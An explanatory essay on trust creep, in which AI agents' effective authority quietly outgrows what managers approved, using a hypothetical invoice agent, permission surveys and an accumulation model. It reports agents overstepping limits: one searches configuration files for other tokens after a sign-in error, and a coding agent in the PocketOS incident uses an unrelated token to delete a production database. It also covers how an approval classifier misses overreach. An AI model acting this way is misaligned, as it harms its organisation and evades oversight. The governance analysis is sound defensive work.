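# Trust creep in organisations running many AI agents

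## How an organisation gives authority to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Organisations deploy agents to answer customers, write software, watch networks and process paperwork. An agent needs authority over the systems it works in to do any of this. Trust creep occurs when that authority grows in practice beyond what an accountable person has decided to allow, without a recorded decision to extend it. An agent's authority comes from a series of settings, which several people may choose at different times and for different reasons.

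Estimates of how many agents a large organisation runs vary widely by source. Salesforce, which sells agents, surveyed 1,050 enterprise IT leaders and found an average of 12 per organisation, projected to rise 67% within two years. According to Techzine, that average describes organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Goryachev (2026) reports in *Fewer Than 15 Agents. That Was the Average in 2025* that the research firm Gartner forecasts more than 150,000 agents in the average enterprise by 2028. The two figures probably count different things, since the forecast makes sense only if it includes every small assistant that an employee sets up.

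### What the invoice agent receives

A hypothetical manufacturer receives about 3,000 supplier invoices a month. Clerks in its accounts-payable team compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and mark it as ready to pay if all three agree. The company now deploys an agent to mark the invoices that match and draft an email to the supplier where the figures differ. The treasurer still releases the money. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this kind of delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up work.

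The agent first needs an identity, which is the account it signs in with and under which the accounting system logs its actions. The company can create an account for this agent alone, let it use a service account shared with other software, or let it sign in as one of the clerks. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey report for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, found all three in use: 36% of organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% had agents on shared service accounts and 31% ran them under an employee's identity. The most common arrangement, at 52%, was an application or "workload" identity, which belongs to a piece of software. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many organisations evidently use more than one arrangement. These figures are rough. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the survey had 228 responses and that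 Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

If the invoice agent uses a clerk's account, it can do whatever the clerk can do, and the log attributes its actions to the clerk. Only 32% of the organisations in Baron's survey could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Microsoft's Entra software, which manages accounts for many companies, lets an agent act either on behalf of a user or under its own identity with its own permissions. Microsoft recommends the agent's own identity for scheduled work that needs no user, such as the invoice agent's overnight runs.

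The agent then needs credentials to prove that it may use the account. The quickest kind to set up is a static API key, a long string of characters that works until someone cancels it. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key proves nothing about who presents it, usually opens a whole service rather than part of it, and often lies unprotected in configuration files and logs. A survey by Strata (2026), another vendor, reports that 44% of organisations rely on static keys for their agents. One alternative is Microsoft's design, in which an agent identity holds no credentials of its own. Microsoft instead uses the template from which the identity was created (the "blueprint") to obtain access tokens on the agent's behalf.

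The agent also needs tools and permissions, and normally needs both to take an action. A tool is a function that the agent's software makes available to the AI model, such as "search invoices", "update supplier record" or "send email". A permission belongs to the agent's account and determines what the accounting system will accept from it. At the manufacturer, the IT engineer who sets up the agent gives its account the ready-made role of accounts-payable clerk, because the role exists and covers the work. The role also covers tasks beyond that work. For example, clerks edit supplier records when a supplier moves office, so the agent can now edit them too.

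That role breaks the rule of least privilege, under which an identity holds only the permissions its present task needs. The rule is hard to apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST. For example, nobody may know whether the invoice agent needs the purchasing team's correspondence to explain discrepancies until the first one appears. NIST has not settled the matter since. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), the project page of its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has a summary of public comments and a request for more, but no finished guide.

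The clerk role is also a standing permission, which stays active between tasks until someone removes it. The agent's account can still edit supplier records when there is no invoice to process. A company can instead issue a permission for one task and let it lapse afterwards. An agent can also get more access later. In Microsoft's system, a new agent identity starts with limited permissions, and either the agent or the people responsible for it can request a bundle of additional ones.

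Finally, the organisation names the people responsible for the agent. Microsoft distinguishes an owner, who handles technical administration, from a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. It requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, but an owner is optional. At the manufacturer, the IT engineer is the owner and the accounts-payable manager is the sponsor.

### Granted, approved and effective authority

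Granted authority is everything an agent's credentials and settings technically allow it to do. Approved authority is what an accountable person has knowingly decided the agent may do, as last recorded. Before the launch, the accounts-payable manager signed a one-page request allowing the agent to read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, mark matches and draft emails. The agent can also change a supplier's bank account number, which determines where the next payment goes. This is within its granted authority because the clerk role includes it, but outside its approved authority because the request does not mention it and the manager never considered it.

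Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, treats this sort of gap as a defect in the delegation itself. He argues that legitimate delegation needs explicit authorization and a bounded scope, and that it fails where authority comes from default settings or broad consent without meaningful user control. Even if a manager can't list every permission in advance, they can list the tasks, and someone who knows the accounting system can then point out that the proposed role goes beyond them.

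A line in the agent's written instructions, such as "never change bank details", would not reduce its granted authority. According to the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, written instructions influence what the model attempts, while the surrounding software enforces the permission rules. To prevent the agent from changing the bank account number, the engineer has to change the role or block the action in the software.

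An agent's effective authority is what it can do without a check that would probably stop a wrong action. Suppose the software holds every change to a supplier record until a clerk confirms it, and the clerk telephones the supplier before confirming a new bank account. Changing the bank account is then outside the agent's effective authority, although the agent has permission to do it. If the clerk later starts confirming such changes without looking, they come within the agent's effective authority even though no setting has changed.

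| Action by the invoice agent | Granted | Approved | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a matching invoice as ready to pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email a supplier about a discrepancy | Yes | Drafts only | No, while a clerk reads each draft before it goes out |
| Change a supplier's bank account number | Yes | No | No, while a clerk telephones the supplier first |
| Release a payment | No | No | No |

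An engineer can, at least in principle, determine an agent's granted authority from its settings. The signed request records its approved authority, and if nobody wrote the approval down, there is nothing to compare the settings with. Effective authority is harder to determine because someone has to find out what the checks catch, for instance by submitting a false bank account number and seeing whether the clerk telephones to verify it.

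Effective authority can even exceed granted authority. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a sign-in error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An invoice agent that found the treasurer's key this way could release payments even if its own account could not.

### Approval modes

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes what an agent's tools let it do from how far it acts without its user. A developer can set each independently. The essay's five levels follow the user's role, from operator, who makes most of the decisions, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Whether the clerk at the manufacturer is an approver or an observer depends largely on the approval mode, the setting that determines which actions go ahead without a person's consent. Claude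 Code offers a full range of modes, and companies can build their own agents on the same software.

In the most cautious arrangement, the software asks for approval each time. In Anthropic's version, called Manual mode, Claude Code waits for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. With 3,000 invoices a month, that means a great many requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests. Most of the proposed actions may well be harmless, so the high acceptance rate is not proof of carelessness, but Anthropic also describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

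An allow rule is a saved setting that lets an agent perform a class of actions without asking again. A narrow rule such as "update invoice status" covers routine work, but a broad one such as "any call to the accounting system" also covers actions involving the bank account number. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode. In a strict variant, the software runs pre-approved actions and refuses anything that would otherwise raise a question. This suits an agent that works at night, when no clerk is there to answer.

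In automated review, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode first lets through read-only actions, actions covered by a narrow allow rule, and edits inside the project folder. It suspends the broadest allow rules, which many users had set up for convenience, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The second model, a classifier, then judges the remaining actions in two stages. The first stage is fast, gives a yes or a no, and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and reasons through whatever the first has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

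Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. These are a vendor's measurements of its own product, and 52 cases are few, though the result is not flattering. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to more than the user meant. The same mistake could let the invoice agent overreach when a clerk types "sort out the problem with this supplier". Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the mode where the stakes are high.

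Finally, a user can switch the checks off. In Anthropic's bypassPermissions mode, tool calls run immediately, except for a few especially destructive actions and anything a deny rule blocks. In such a mode, an invoice agent's effective authority would nearly equal its granted authority.

A user of Claude Code can change mode with a keystroke, and the prompt for a single command may include an option to approve it and switch the whole session to auto mode. The default mode can also change without any action by the customer. An earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as a research preview, but in current versions it is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal. Claude Code displays a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default. Unattended runs, such as the invoice agent's, start in Manual mode unless someone has set another, and the software refuses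 any call that needs approval and doesn't have it.

### Why personnel events miss an agent

Companies already use personnel records to manage employees' access. When a clerk joins, her new record prompts IT to open an account with the permissions for her job. When she moves to purchasing, IT should replace her old permissions with new ones, and when she leaves, IT disables the account. The routine is imperfect, particularly when people change jobs and keep their old permissions, but each step starts with an event that someone outside IT has reason to record.

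An AI agent has no personnel file. Its job changes when someone edits its instructions, connects a new tool or replaces the underlying model, and the personnel department is not told. Whether staff changes affect the agent depends on the account it uses. If an invoice agent runs on a clerk's account, the clerk's promotion may widen the agent's permissions. Closing her account when she leaves stops the agent in the middle of the month, so her colleagues have a reason to keep the account open. If the agent runs on a shared service account, staff changes do not affect its permissions or stop it from running.

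An agent with its own identity is linked to the personnel system only through its sponsor. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* states that when a sponsor leaves, the software automatically transfers sponsorship to that person's manager. At the manufacturer, the finance director would become accountable for an agent she may never have heard of, because of a request someone else signed. The transfer does not in itself prompt anyone to reconsider the agent's permissions. Microsoft does set expiry dates on some access and notifies the sponsor beforehand, which can partly replace the prompt to end access that comes when an employee resigns.

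A company also can't count on an agent staying linked to an active sponsor. Rencore sells software for governing agents that counts how many of each agent's sponsors have disabled accounts. This shows that a vendor thought such agents worth counting, but not how common they are. A company can also withdraw access only from agents it knows about, and in the survey that Strata reports, 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their active agents.

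## What trust creep is, and what it is not

When the manufacturer launched its invoice agent, the accounts-payable manager had approved everything the agent could do unchecked. The agent's clerk role gave it too much access, but a human clerk read each email before it went out and phoned suppliers to confirm new bank accounts. If a year later the agent can change bank accounts unchecked, and nobody has decided that it should, trust creep has occurred.

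### The definition

It helps to treat authority as a set of actions. Let A(t) be the agent's approved authority at time t, and E(t) its effective authority at the same time. The unapproved part of its effective authority is then

X(t) = E(t) \ A(t),

which means everything in E(t) that is not in A(t). Trust creep has occurred between two dates if X contains actions at the later date that it did not contain at the earlier one. A recorded decision to extend the agent's authority adds the new actions to A and so keeps them out of X. The manufacturer's first year might go like this:

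| Month | What happens | Actions in X |
|---|---|---|
| January | The agent starts work | None |
| March | The engineer lets the agent edit purchase orders, so that it can correct typing errors | Edit purchase orders |
| June | The clerk stops telephoning suppliers before confirming new bank accounts | Edit purchase orders, change bank account numbers |
| September | The manager learns of the purchase-order edits and signs a request that covers them | Change bank account numbers |

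In March, X grows because the agent gets more permissions. The engineer chose this, but nobody asked the manager, who is accountable for what the agent may do. The change is also more serious than it looks, because the agent can now alter an order to match the invoice. In June, X grows because a check weakens. Comparing the agent's settings from month to month would reveal the March change but not the June one.

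X can also grow when approval lapses. If the manager had approved the agent only until December and it was still running in January, it would have no new abilities, but it would no longer have approval for what it did. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between people and agents, calls this "overextension of delegated authority". The user grants no new authority, but the old grant is treated as lasting longer or reaching further than it did.

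An agent that has too much authority on its first day is over-permissioned, but that is not trust creep. If the clerk had never telephoned anyone, changing bank accounts would have been in X from January, and X would not have grown. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, call excess scope at the outset the most common way of failing to set proper bounds. A company can fix excess scope by setting agents up more carefully, whereas creep requires someone to review their authority again later. Excess scope can also make creep possible. Skipping a telephone call was enough to let the agent change bank details only because its role had included them from the start.

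### Related terms

Security staff have long known a similar problem with employees' accounts. TechTarget's glossary entry *privilege creep* defines it as the gradual accumulation of access rights beyond what people need for their jobs, often because they keep old rights when they change posts. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* calls it "authorization creep". Privilege creep is judged by comparing a person's access with the needs of the job, while trust creep is judged by comparing what an agent can do unchecked with what someone approved. If a manager knowingly approves access that an agent doesn't need, that is privilege creep but not trust creep. The clerk's neglected telephone calls are only trust creep, because the agent's access rights stay the same.

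Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, which sells data-access software, considers privilege creep among agents a different problem from privilege creep among employees. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he points out that one agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and may create another agent to do part of a task. These are reasons to expect agents' access to grow less predictably, but he is still describing access and says little about checks that stop working.

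Function creep concerns purpose. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Suppose the manufacturer starts using the invoice agent's discrepancy notes to rate its suppliers. The agent reads and writes the same things as before, so X has not grown, but its work now serves a purpose that the suppliers might object to. If buyers then start dropping suppliers because of the ratings without checking them, the agent in effect decides who keeps a contract, and that is trust creep as well. Koops also observes that "function creep" is a pejorative term that people use to call for a debate. "Trust creep" sounds pejorative too, but by the definition above it means only that a decision is missing, and the growth itself may turn out to be harmless.

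Normalisation of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how departures from an organisation's norms become ingrained in it. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to find misconduct but found that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making procedure. Hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, although the design did not allow for this. After the first incident, engineers decided that the joint could tolerate the damage. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that each safe return then reinforced the belief that erosion was no threat.

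People similarly relax their checks on an agent because nothing went wrong the last time, but NASA's managers put their acceptance on record. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, found that managers had designated both the O-ring erosion and the later foam strikes "acceptable risks" in formal reviews before launch. In the notation above, A grew along with E, and X stayed empty while the danger increased. A company's managers could do the same with an agent if they compared each small extension only with the previous one and never with the original request. Recording a decision prevents trust creep by definition, but the decision can still be a bad one.

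"Authority drift" has at least two meanings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses it for a change that can happen within a single task. The permission that takes effect at a tool becomes broader, harder to trace to a person or less limited in time than the authority granted when the task began. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and the agent passes work to a second agent without passing on the read-only limit. Such drift can be over in seconds and is judged against the authority granted at the start of the task, whereas trust creep usually takes weeks or months and is judged against a recorded approval. If every task drifts in the same way and nobody corrects it, the organisation has trust creep too.

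The security vendor Netskope uses the phrase differently. In its marketing post *AI Authority Drift* (2026), it means that an agent's permissions have expanded beyond what someone originally approved, as happened at the manufacturer in March. Surapani and colleagues have a separate term for this, "tool-set drift". Their example is an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. They recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool.

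Trust creep is also different from an agent breaking its limits. Suppose the invoice agent finds the treasurer's key in a configuration file and uses it to release a payment. The agent has overstepped, but trust creep is about what the organisation let it reach. If someone left the key there in April, X grew in April, whether or not the agent ever used the key. If the key had been there since launch, the agent was over-permissioned from the start. Trust creep can also happen while the agent stays within its permissions and follows its instructions.

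Finally, an organisation can extend an agent's authority on purpose. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing so in stages. People approve each action at first, and agents take on more as they perform reliably within defined boundaries, while monitoring and the means to intervene stay in place. An agent might end up with the same authority as it would through creep, but someone will have chosen to grant it and can explain why.

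### Hard cases

**A better model replaces the old one, and its permissions stay the same.** This is not trust creep in itself. Effective authority (E) depends on what permissions and checks allow, not on skill, so E already included actions the old model lacked the skill to attempt. But the checks may work less well on the new model. A clerk who caught the old model's mistakes because they were obvious may miss subtler ones, in which case E has grown.

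It can also be unclear whether an old approval still holds after the agent changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this the problem of authorization continuity and proposes that the original grant specify which later changes to the agent it survives. For instance, the manager's request might allow only minor updates to the named model. Replacing the model would then end the approval, and everything the agent went on doing unchecked would fall into X. If the request doesn't mention the model, as most probably don't, the definition doesn't make clear whether the approval survives a replacement. The company should decide this when it approves the agent.

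**The person responsible leaves.** When the accounts-payable manager resigns, her signed request still exists and the agent can do no more than before, so X does not grow. But Bucci and colleagues argue that authority depends on whether the person behind it can still redirect the agent, revoke its permissions or confirm an action at the moment the agent acts. In practice, a successor who has never seen the request can do none of these. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent has not changed.

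The situation is different when the person who leaves was also the check. If the clerk who phoned suppliers to confirm bank account changes moves to another department and her replacement doesn't know about the calls, those changes enter X on the replacement's first day. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a related case in which nobody left. An agent took over an engineer's place in an approval process, along with the engineer's permissions. The process required a second person, and the engineer still counted as that person despite no longer making the decision.

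**A reviewer still clicks "approve" but no longer reads.** This is the kind of trust creep that is hardest to see, because the settings are the same and the log still has a human approval beside every action. Its start is also hard to date, because attention fades gradually. Suppose the manufacturer tests the clerk with 20 false bank account numbers in January and she catches 19, then repeats the test in June and she catches 8. She now misses more than half, so her check no longer counts as one that would probably stop a wrong action. The threshold is a matter of choice, and a company might reasonably set it much higher where a single mistake could cost a great deal.

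**A manager knows of the growth and says nothing.** Suppose the manager notices in June that the telephone calls have stopped, and is content with the change. This is still trust creep, because approved authority means what someone has decided and recorded. One could argue that her silence amounts to consent, particularly in a small firm where people settle most things without paperwork. But without a record, her successor can't find the decision, an auditor can't compare it with the settings, and she can deny it if money goes missing. She probably deserves more blame than a manager who never noticed. A two-line email to the engineer would count as approval, provided that it named the action and she understood what she was allowing.

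### Why an extension needs a decision

A missing decision matters only if there is a good reason to require one. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's authority should match the evidence that it is reliable and the cost of its errors.
2. A track record is evidence only about the tasks and conditions in which the agent built it.
3. Authority that grows silently extends trust beyond those tasks and conditions without anyone comparing the extension with the evidence.
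4. Therefore, someone should decide on an extension before it takes effect.

The least controversial idea is that an agent's authority should match the evidence and the stakes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that agents should be given less authority when the evidence is weaker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that the reliability an agent needs depends on how autonomously it acts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

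A simple calculation shows how cost comes in. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes through, d the chance that a check catches it, and c the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose the agent wrongly marks 1 invoice in 100, each error costs €50 to put right, and a clerk who rechecks the invoices would catch 90% of the errors. The recheck saves €0.45 per invoice on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes €1 of the clerk's time. Now suppose the agent gets only 1 bank account change in 1,000 wrong, but each wrong change costs €80,000. A telephone call that catches 90% of these errors saves €72 per change on average and might cost €5. The bank account changes therefore need the check, even though the agent gets them wrong a tenth as often.

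People are most likely to go wrong when judging the claim about track records. If the agent matches 9,000 invoices in three months and an audit finds no errors, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 in 9,000, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely on every invoice. This is strong evidence about matching invoices, but it is not direct evidence about changing bank accounts, which the agent has never done alone. A record built under supervision also doesn't show how the agent performs by itself. If a clerk corrected the agent's emails for three months, the lack of complaints from suppliers reflects the work of both. Once the clerk stops reading the emails, errors may take longer to surface, so the record can look better than it should.

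Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's boosters, ran into this limit the night before the Challenger launch. They had advised against launching below 53°F, based on data from earlier flights. It was 36°F at liftoff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that the engineers had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion. A long run of safe returns in warmer weather could not show what that effect would be.

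Silent growth does not always give an agent too much authority. The agent may be good at the new task, but if so, the organisation has been lucky, because nobody checked. A manager could approve each extension, or approve a rule in advance under which the agent gains authority after passing a test. But NASA's reviews show that a signature is not enough. Vaughan found that the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information and ended up ratifying those groups' assessments. Whoever decides on an extension needs evidence that does not come only from the people who want it, and should compare the agent's resulting authority with what was originally approved.

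### Objections

Skill at one task can carry over to similar tasks. A company that trusts an accountant with invoices will usually trust her with credit notes without a new test, and a model that handles invoices may well handle credit notes too. Whoever decides on an extension can take this similarity into account, but it doesn't determine how much harm an error would do, as the bank account example shows. General progress is also a weak guide to particular strengths. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that aspects of reliability improve unevenly from one generation of models to the next, with clear gains in safety but little in consistency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that even a highly capable agent's autonomy remains a deliberate design choice.

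Another objection is that withholding authority wastes staff time, since clerks may spend hours on work that the agent could do. Anthropic has found that agents are often given less autonomy than they can handle. If so, some silent growth may bring an agent's authority closer to what it ought to be. But creep is a poor way to correct the problem, because people drop the checks that bore them and grant the permissions that save them time, and those may not be the ones where the agent is most reliable. A company that is too cautious can deliberately extend an agent's authority, and requiring a deliberate decision does not favour refusal.

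The most serious objection is that deciding every small grant takes more effort than it is worth, and may even cause the trust creep it is meant to prevent. NIST warned in its handbook that when requests for access take too long, people ask for more than they need to avoid the next delay. Surapani and colleagues expect the same with agents. They think that asking for authorization too often produces fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, and that burdensome governance leads people to run agents the organisation doesn't know about.

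This objection defeats the requirement only if someone must approve each permission individually, not if they can approve classes of action. The manager could approve read access to all purchasing records in one decision and require a separate decision for anything that moves money. Zhang and Zhang propose something similar, a fixed ceiling on the effects an agent can have. The agent's authority can expand below the ceiling when it meets specified evidence conditions, but evidence the agent produces can never raise the ceiling. Growth within these limits is not trust creep, because a person approved the ceiling and the conditions in advance.

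Approving classes of action doesn't stop small grants from adding up. Netskope's post includes a second-hand story about an access review where nobody could list everything a coding agent could reach. The agent had started with access to a code repository and had since gained access to a ticketing system, a documentation tool and a data store that nobody remembered approving. Three teams had each made one reasonable decision without talking to the others. The story can't be checked and comes from a company that sells a remedy, but it describes a real weakness in any exemption for small grants. Grants that are each too minor to justify a decision can together give an agent more authority than anyone would have approved.

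## How permissions accumulate

Small grants add up because people notice a missing permission at once but may never notice one that is no longer needed. Suppose the manufacturer buys a subsidiary and the invoice agent can't open the subsidiary's purchase orders. Invoices pile up, and by lunchtime a clerk has asked the engineer for help. The engineer grants the access. If the manufacturer sells the subsidiary two years later, the agent can still open the old orders, but this doesn't delay any invoices, so nobody asks the engineer to remove the access.

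Removing a permission also carries a risk for whoever does it. Suppose an engineer finds one that an agent hasn't used for three months. It could be left over from an old task, or the agent could need it for the year-end accounts. If removing it delays the accounts, the engineer will get the blame. An engineer who leaves it alone will probably hear no more about it, and if someone misuses it in two years' time, the loss falls on the company.

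The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 employees of US companies with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports which credential problems they said their companies had had with "non-human identities", a category that includes service accounts and API keys. The most common, reported by 38%, was disruption or delay from causes such as expired or revoked credentials. One network administrator described a major outage that began with an agent's expired credential and took a long time to trace. Such an outage gives a company a reason to issue credentials that last longer. In the same survey, 27% reported a security incident or breach from identities with too many privileges, but that harm may come long after the access was granted and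 may affect someone other than the person who granted it.

### A simple model

Let N(t) be the number of permissions an agent holds after t months. Each month the organisation grants a new permissions and removes a share r of those the agent already holds:

N(t + 1) = (1 − r) × N(t) + a.

Growth stops when removals equal new grants, at N = a/r. The numbers below are illustrative. In each case the agent starts with 10 permissions.

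| Granted per month (a) | Removed per month (r) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 34 | 82 | 130 | No limit |
| 2 | 2% | 29 | 57 | 73 | 100 |
| 1 | 2% | 19 | 31 | 38 | 50 |
| 2 | 10% | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The limit a/r is the number of permissions granted each month (a) multiplied by the average life of a permission (1/r months). If 2% of permissions disappear each month, they last 50 months on average, so at two new grants a month the number held levels off at 100.

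The first year is a poor guide to later ones. After 12 months, an agent that loses 2% of its permissions a month holds 29, and one that never loses any holds 34. The gap is so small that a company would hardly notice whether anyone was removing permissions. After five years, the first agent holds 73 and the second holds 130.

When a missing permission causes an error that stops work, people have a reason to grant it. Surplus permissions give no such signal, so the removal rate stays low. Halving the rate at which permissions are added has the same effect on the number at which they level off as doubling the rate at which they are removed. An expiry date on each permission would raise the removal rate without anyone having to notice a surplus.

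The model leaves out how real grants probably cluster around the launch and each change of task. It counts a permission to read one folder the same as a permission to release payments. It also counts approved and unapproved permissions alike, so a rising total is not necessarily trust creep.

### Access inherited from employees

An agent that runs under an employee's account, or in a role designed for employees, starts with whatever access that account or role has accumulated. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), the press release for Baron's survey, states that in 52% of cases respondents reported that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems.

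Workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days, according to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026). Cyera and Oso analysed production data on 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. They measured use directly instead of asking people about it, but both sell remedies for the problem. Cyera sells data security, and Oso sells permissions software for agents. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, also had a firm expectation, and writes in Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he had promised to shave his head if it proved wrong.

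Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) defines a permission as an action on a type of resource, such as reading sales records. Someone who can read 500 sales records and opens only one has used that permission in full. The 96% therefore refers to actions people could take but never did, and doesn't measure how many records they opened.

Much of the unused access evidently belongs to people who never opened the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. An agent is more likely to inherit access from someone who works in the application, so the 83% that active users left unused is a better guide to how much excess access it could inherit. Some of that 83% may be for year-end work or emergencies that fell outside the 90 days. The study doesn't show how much access agents have actually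 inherited.

An agent that inherits its permissions from a role can also gain more after launch if the role changes. Cyera reports that more than 80% of access in the systems it studied comes from static profiles, which are bundles of permissions that organisations set up once and expand over time. The invoice agent's clerk role works the same way. If the manufacturer later lets clerks issue credit notes, the engineer adds that permission to the role and the agent can issue them too. The manager who approved the change for the clerks may not have thought of the agent.

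Cyera also examined Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records. One Salesforce permission lets its holder read every record, and another also lets its holder change or delete them. Cyera found that many people still held these permissions long after the original reason for them had gone. This is consistent with a low r, though Cyera doesn't report how often permissions were removed.

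### Credentials that outlast a pilot

A pilot has to work quickly, which favours a static API key. Suppose an engineer gives an invoice agent a key to the whole accounting system for a two-week trial on old invoices. The trial goes well, a manager wants the agent to start on new invoices on Monday, and the engineer keeps the key because it works. Replacing it would take time and might break something, and nobody would see the benefit.

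Baron reports that 23% of respondents said setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days, 20% said four to ten and 7% said more than ten, while 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that long-lived credentials and shared accounts can become practical shortcuts when the work takes days. A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never.

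Atwell reports that 40% of the developers in 1Password's survey give agents persistent access, which nobody revokes when the task is finished. Across all respondents, 34% said their company had failed to replace credentials or had left them active for longer than intended. These figures don't measure how often a pilot is the reason. Jason Meller, a 1Password vice president, says in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that companies usually deploy agents first, add governance afterwards, have an incident and only then write a proper policy.

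### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed the deletion and explained how it happened.

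The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token that would let it. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, says the company had created this token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. But the token gave access to everything in the Railway account, and the volume held production data.

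Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated. Railway later recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware reported, extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

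The founder says Railway gave no warning that the token could delete volumes, and Railway largely concedes this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the "path of least resistance" led to one with more access than the work required. The narrower tokens he describes restrict access to one workspace, project or environment. None seems to be limited to managing domains, which was all this token was for. PocketOS could have kept the token away from production, but perhaps could not have restricted it to domains.

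The token had presumably worked for managing domains without trouble, so nobody had a reason to check what else it allowed. PocketOS gave the token too much access when it created it, but the agent gained that access only when someone either saved the token where the agent could read it or gave the agent access to files that already contained it. Neither step would have looked like a decision to let an agent delete the production database. One incident can't show how common such tokens are.

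### New integrations

People add integrations to solve problems they have noticed. An invoice agent might get access to the email archive to explain discrepancies, then to a shared drive to check contracts, and then to a messaging tool to ask the warehouse about deliveries. An integration can give the agent more access than it needs for the task. If the shared drive also holds payroll files, the agent can now read those too.

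Integrations can also create risks in combination. An agent that can read payroll files and send messages can send payroll data to the wrong person, although neither permission would allow this alone. Whoever approves the messaging tool therefore needs to know which files the agent can already read. Five integrations form 10 pairs to consider and ten form 45, so each new integration takes more work to judge than the last. In Baron's survey, 79% of respondents agreed that agents introduce new access pathways that are difficult to monitor.

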